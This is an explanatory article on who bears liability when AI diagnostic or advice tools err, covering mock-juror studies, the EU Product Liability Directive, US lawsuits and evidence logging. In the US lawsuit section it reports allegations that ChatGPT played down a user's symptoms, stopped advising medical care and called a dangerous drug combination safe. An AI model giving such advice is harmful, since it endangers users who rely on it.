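Most malpractice cases settle, so researchers have few verdicts to study and instead ask members of the public to judge invented cases. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes one such experiment, in which 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and 682 read about one who missed a cancer. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the story. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient.

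| What participants were told about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly for overruling a correct alarm than for missing the bleed without any AI. When the AI also missed the bleed, this did not clearly protect the radiologist unless participants learned the AI's error rate. The researchers suggest that error rates remind people that AI is imperfect. Participants may also have reasoned that a bleed must have been hard to see if an AI that is seldom wrong missed it. Error rates had smaller effects in the cancer story, and with about 136 people per version, those effects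 could be due to chance.

A radiologist may be easier to defend after reading the scan twice, once before seeing the AI's result and once after. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment with 282 participants, in which AI correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist rejected the alarm. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after a single reading with the AI's result already available, compared with 53% after two readings. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026) that a second reading takes time.

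These results suggest that American law may reward doctors for agreeing with an alarm even when they think it is false. Fear of a lawsuit could therefore add to automation bias. Grayson Baird, another of the researchers, points out that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary tests. But the participants read short accounts, while real jurors hear competing experts and discuss the case together.

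German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so Tacconelli and colleagues also tested physicians. They analysed ratings collected in 2023 and 2024 from 248 German physicians, 1,202 American adults and 1,358 German adults. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose and rated how reasonable the doctor's decision had been from 1 to 7. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, German physicians gave an average of 6.03 to a doctor who accepted the advice and 5.31 to one who rejected it. American adults gave averages of 5.45 and 4.74, respectively. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting the advice received similar ratings.

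The American results match those of an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). They are evidence against the worry that liability law will stop doctors from following good AI advice, but they concern treatment and do not show how courts would judge a misread photograph. There seem to be no comparable experiments about mechanics.

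### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

To sue the app maker for negligence, the patient would have to find out how the company designed and tested its software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) removes the need to prove carelessness, but the claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. It covers products first placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026.

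Under the Directive, software counts as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud and whether or not the user pays. Information does not count as a product, so the text of an e-book on car repair is outside the rules. An app maker might argue that a diagnosis such as "the leak is harmless" is also just information. The claimant could reply that the defect lies in the software that produced the diagnosis. This is probably the better argument, because the Directive expressly treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, but courts have not yet decided the question.

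A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed melanoma may not prove a defect, since even an accurate app misses some cancers when it works as designed. The patient's case would be stronger if the app missed far more melanomas than its maker had stated, or accepted a blurred photograph that it should have rejected. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

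Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to comply, or if the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If a proven defect typically causes the kind of damage that occurred, the court must presume that it caused the damage.

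Another presumption applies when proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity. The claimant then only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The Directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example and says that claimants should not have to explain an AI system's inner workings. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

**Damage.** The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that is not used for work. It does not cover property used only for work or purely financial losses. The cyclist could claim for a broken leg and a broken bicycle, but a driver who bought an unnecessary starter motor could not claim its price under these rules.

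Damage to the defective product itself is not covered either. If a separate phone app wrongly classified the leak as harmless, the driver could claim for damage to a private car. If the car's built-in diagnostic system made the same mistake, it would count as a component of the car, and damage to the car would be excluded.

The app maker is liable for the whole app, including a defective model inside it. The model's developer can be liable too, unless the developer proves that the app's design or the app maker's instructions caused the defect. If the developer is outside the EU, the claimant may be able to sue its importer or authorised representative. The dermatologist's carelessness does not reduce what either company owes the patient, although the patient's own carelessness may. The dermatologist and mechanic provide services, so claims against them still depend on national negligence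 law.

A claimant has three years to sue from when they learned, or could have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to sue normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury takes a long time to appear.

### Late national laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Member states have to turn the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will probably be late. About two months before the deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had finished, 12 other countries had started, and the remaining 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress (Eversheds Sutherland, *Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). Germany published its Act on 27 October (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). Ireland had still not published a draft by 4 December (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability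 Directive*, 2026).

Where a country is late in adopting the new law, an injured person will probably have to rely on existing national law, because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. National versions also differ. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficult proof, which makes the rule easier for claimants to use.

The old and new rules will operate side by side for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An app released in November 2026 falls under the old rules, but a later update can bring it under the new ones if it substantially modifies the app. Broadly, this means the update changes what the app does in a way the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee, and either makes the app riskier or creates a new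 hazard. Replacing the underlying model might qualify, but a small correction probably would not.

The EU had planned a second law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would drop the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that US Vice President JD Vance's criticism of EU AI regulation at a Paris summit shortly beforehand may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal was already in trouble. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

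The proposal would have given claimants more procedural help in fault-based cases. Without it, the patient can use the Directive's disclosure rules and presumptions when suing the app maker, but depends on national law when suing the hospital.

The United Kingdom may follow the EU. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, has proposed treating software and AI as products. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, so the law will not change soon.

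### American lawsuits and bills

American law has no general rule on whether an AI system's output is a product. Several lawsuits over medical advice raise the question, but their claims are still allegations. Becker's *OpenAI faces mounting lawsuits, state scrutiny over ChatGPT Health* describes a suit filed by Scott Winters in July 2026. Winters alleges that GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, played down his worsening symptoms and told him to stay at home in a recliner, contributing to a nearly fatal blood clot in his lungs. He accuses OpenAI of negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence.

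OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. Reuters' *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the chatbot at first advised Winters to see a professional but later stopped doing so. Proving this would weaken any defence based on warnings. In another case, a Texas couple allege that their 19-year-old son died of an overdose after ChatGPT told him two substances were safe to combine.

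One important early ruling came in a case about a different kind of harm. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the conversations. The judge did not decide whether the app was defective. No jury decided this either, because Garcia agreed to settle in January 2026, according to *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026).

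On that reasoning, a claim that a repair app failed to check whether a photograph had uploaded would concern its design. A claim based only on the sentence "the leak is harmless" would be harder to make. An older case about identifying things from pictures, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), also favours the defence. Two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, but added that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

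The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that full FDA approval of a medical device generally blocks state-law claims that the device should have been safer. Most AI devices were instead cleared because they resemble older devices, which generally does not block such claims. The two lawsuits over the TruDi surgical navigation system allege that its AI contributed to the patients' strokes, but this has not been proven.

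Congress has several proposals but has not passed any of them:

- The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability principles to AI, according to McCarty (2026), in *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI*.
- A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.
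- A House draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Negligence and product liability are mostly state law. If an override of state law covered ordinary injury claims as well as laws written for AI, it could remove the claims that Winters is now making.

### Disclaimers, indemnities and insurance

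In its terms, OpenAI tells users not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. Such a disclaimer may persuade a court that a user was careless, but its effect is limited. The cyclist never agreed to the repair assistant's terms. Under the EU Directive, a company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, and a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. British consumer law also prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

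Contracts matter more between companies. A hospital can ask the app maker for an indemnity, a promise to cover the hospital's losses if the app is at fault. If the indemnity is capped at £1 million and the patient is awarded £3 million, the hospital may have to pay the other £2 million.

Some makers of autonomous systems accept more responsibility. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye-screening system LumineticsCore, has said it accepts liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems should do this, because they are best placed to manage the risk. Such a promise would not normally cover a clinic that received a correct result and failed to refer the patient.

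In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A garage whose policy includes such an exclusion could be uninsured for the brake accident. A doctor's malpractice policy is separate and may have different terms, so both should check their coverage before using an assistant.

### What logs, images and model versions can prove

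Even a favourable rule is of little use if nobody can establish what the software received and what it replied.

| Record | What it can help to prove |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | Whether the leak or the mole's warning signs were visible |
| Image as the model received it | Whether resizing or compression removed the detail |
| Model version and settings | Which software to test again |
| Full conversation | What the user reported and which warnings appeared |
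| Reviewer's first opinion and viewing time | Whether a person really checked |

These records can shift liability from one company to another. Suppose the mechanic's photograph clearly shows amber fluid, but the app reduced it to a low-detail image that lost the colour. The model's developer could argue that the app maker's setting caused the mistake. If the log instead shows that no image reached the model, both companies would bear some responsibility, the app maker because its app failed to deliver the photograph and the developer because its model described a wet patch in a photograph it never received.

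An expert would need to run the original version many times with the same image and settings, because a correct answer from a newer model proves little about the old one. If the original called the leak harmless in 90 of 100 runs, the mistake was systematic. If it did so only once, the developer could argue that the answer was a rare error, although a rare error involving brakes may still be a defect. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, five months before Winters sued, so he would probably need the company's cooperation or a court order to test it.

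German courts will be able to order the disclosure of such evidence. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*, which describes the draft Act, lists design records, testing materials and data from monitoring the product in use. A&O Shearman explains that the final Act extends disclosure to third parties. A patient who sued only the app maker could therefore also seek the model developer's records. The developer could refuse to reveal trade secrets, and the court would not presume from its refusal that the app was defective.

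Disclosure begins only after the patient has sued. At a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, Germany's consumer federation asked for a right to information before a lawsuit, according to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). Gerhard Wagner, a law professor, saw little practical need for this right because companies with good evidence would volunteer it to discourage a hopeless claim. But a company whose records would help the patient has an incentive to withhold them.

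Missing logs can count against a maker if the law required the product to keep them. The AI Act's logging duty does not apply to diagnostic devices until August 2028, and it will not cover an ordinary repair chatbot. The Directive requires defendants to disclose only the evidence they have, so a company that deleted the photograph as a matter of routine before anyone complained might not face a presumption of defect. Patients and drivers should therefore save the photograph and the full conversation.

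### Who should bear the loss

One view is that the person who signs off on the diagnosis should be liable. The dermatologist can examine the patient and order a biopsy, and the mechanic can inspect the brakes. Both may check more carefully if they could be sued. Courts have tended to agree. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of the law in the UK and Ireland, found courts reluctant to hold developers liable instead of clinicians.

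Requiring a reviewer to sign a diagnosis does not give them enough time to check it or an independent opinion. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Holding only the signer liable would also give a hospital's supplier less reason to improve its software. It would leave nobody liable when an app discharges patients without a reviewer or a driver at home asks a chatbot about a car, because nobody signs.

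The argument for holding developers liable is that they have the error data and can correct a mistake for every user at once. They can also spread the cost across users. If an app checked a million moles a year and its developer had to pay £200,000 in each of 50 cases, that would come to £10 million, or £10 per check. A hospital could probably afford that. The maker of a free repair assistant could not, and might respond by making it refuse every question about brakes. Some drivers would then go to a garage, but others would keep driving, with no incorrect diagnosis on which to base a claim.

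Developers also cannot prevent every mistake. Other people take the images, and the developer of a general model may know nothing about a particular repair app that uses it. This is a reason to divide liability according to what each party controls. The model developer would be liable for known weaknesses it did not disclose, the app maker for settings and for accepting unusable images, the hospital for staffing, and the dermatologist for a careless reading.

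Dividing the blame takes time and expert evidence, and an injured person should not have to wait for it. Joint liability lets the claimant collect the full amount from any liable defendant, who can then seek contributions from the others. This can be harsh, because if the app maker were 80% responsible but bankrupt, a model developer that was 20% responsible might have to pay everything. But the developer earned money from the app and could have asked the app maker to carry insurance, while the patient could do neither.

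It therefore seems fairest to divide the cost between defendants according to how much control each had, with joint liability to protect the injured person. In the melanoma case, the dermatologist would pay a small share if the hospital allowed only a few seconds per patient. The mechanic would pay a larger share, because checking the brake fluid was quick and did not depend on the assistant.
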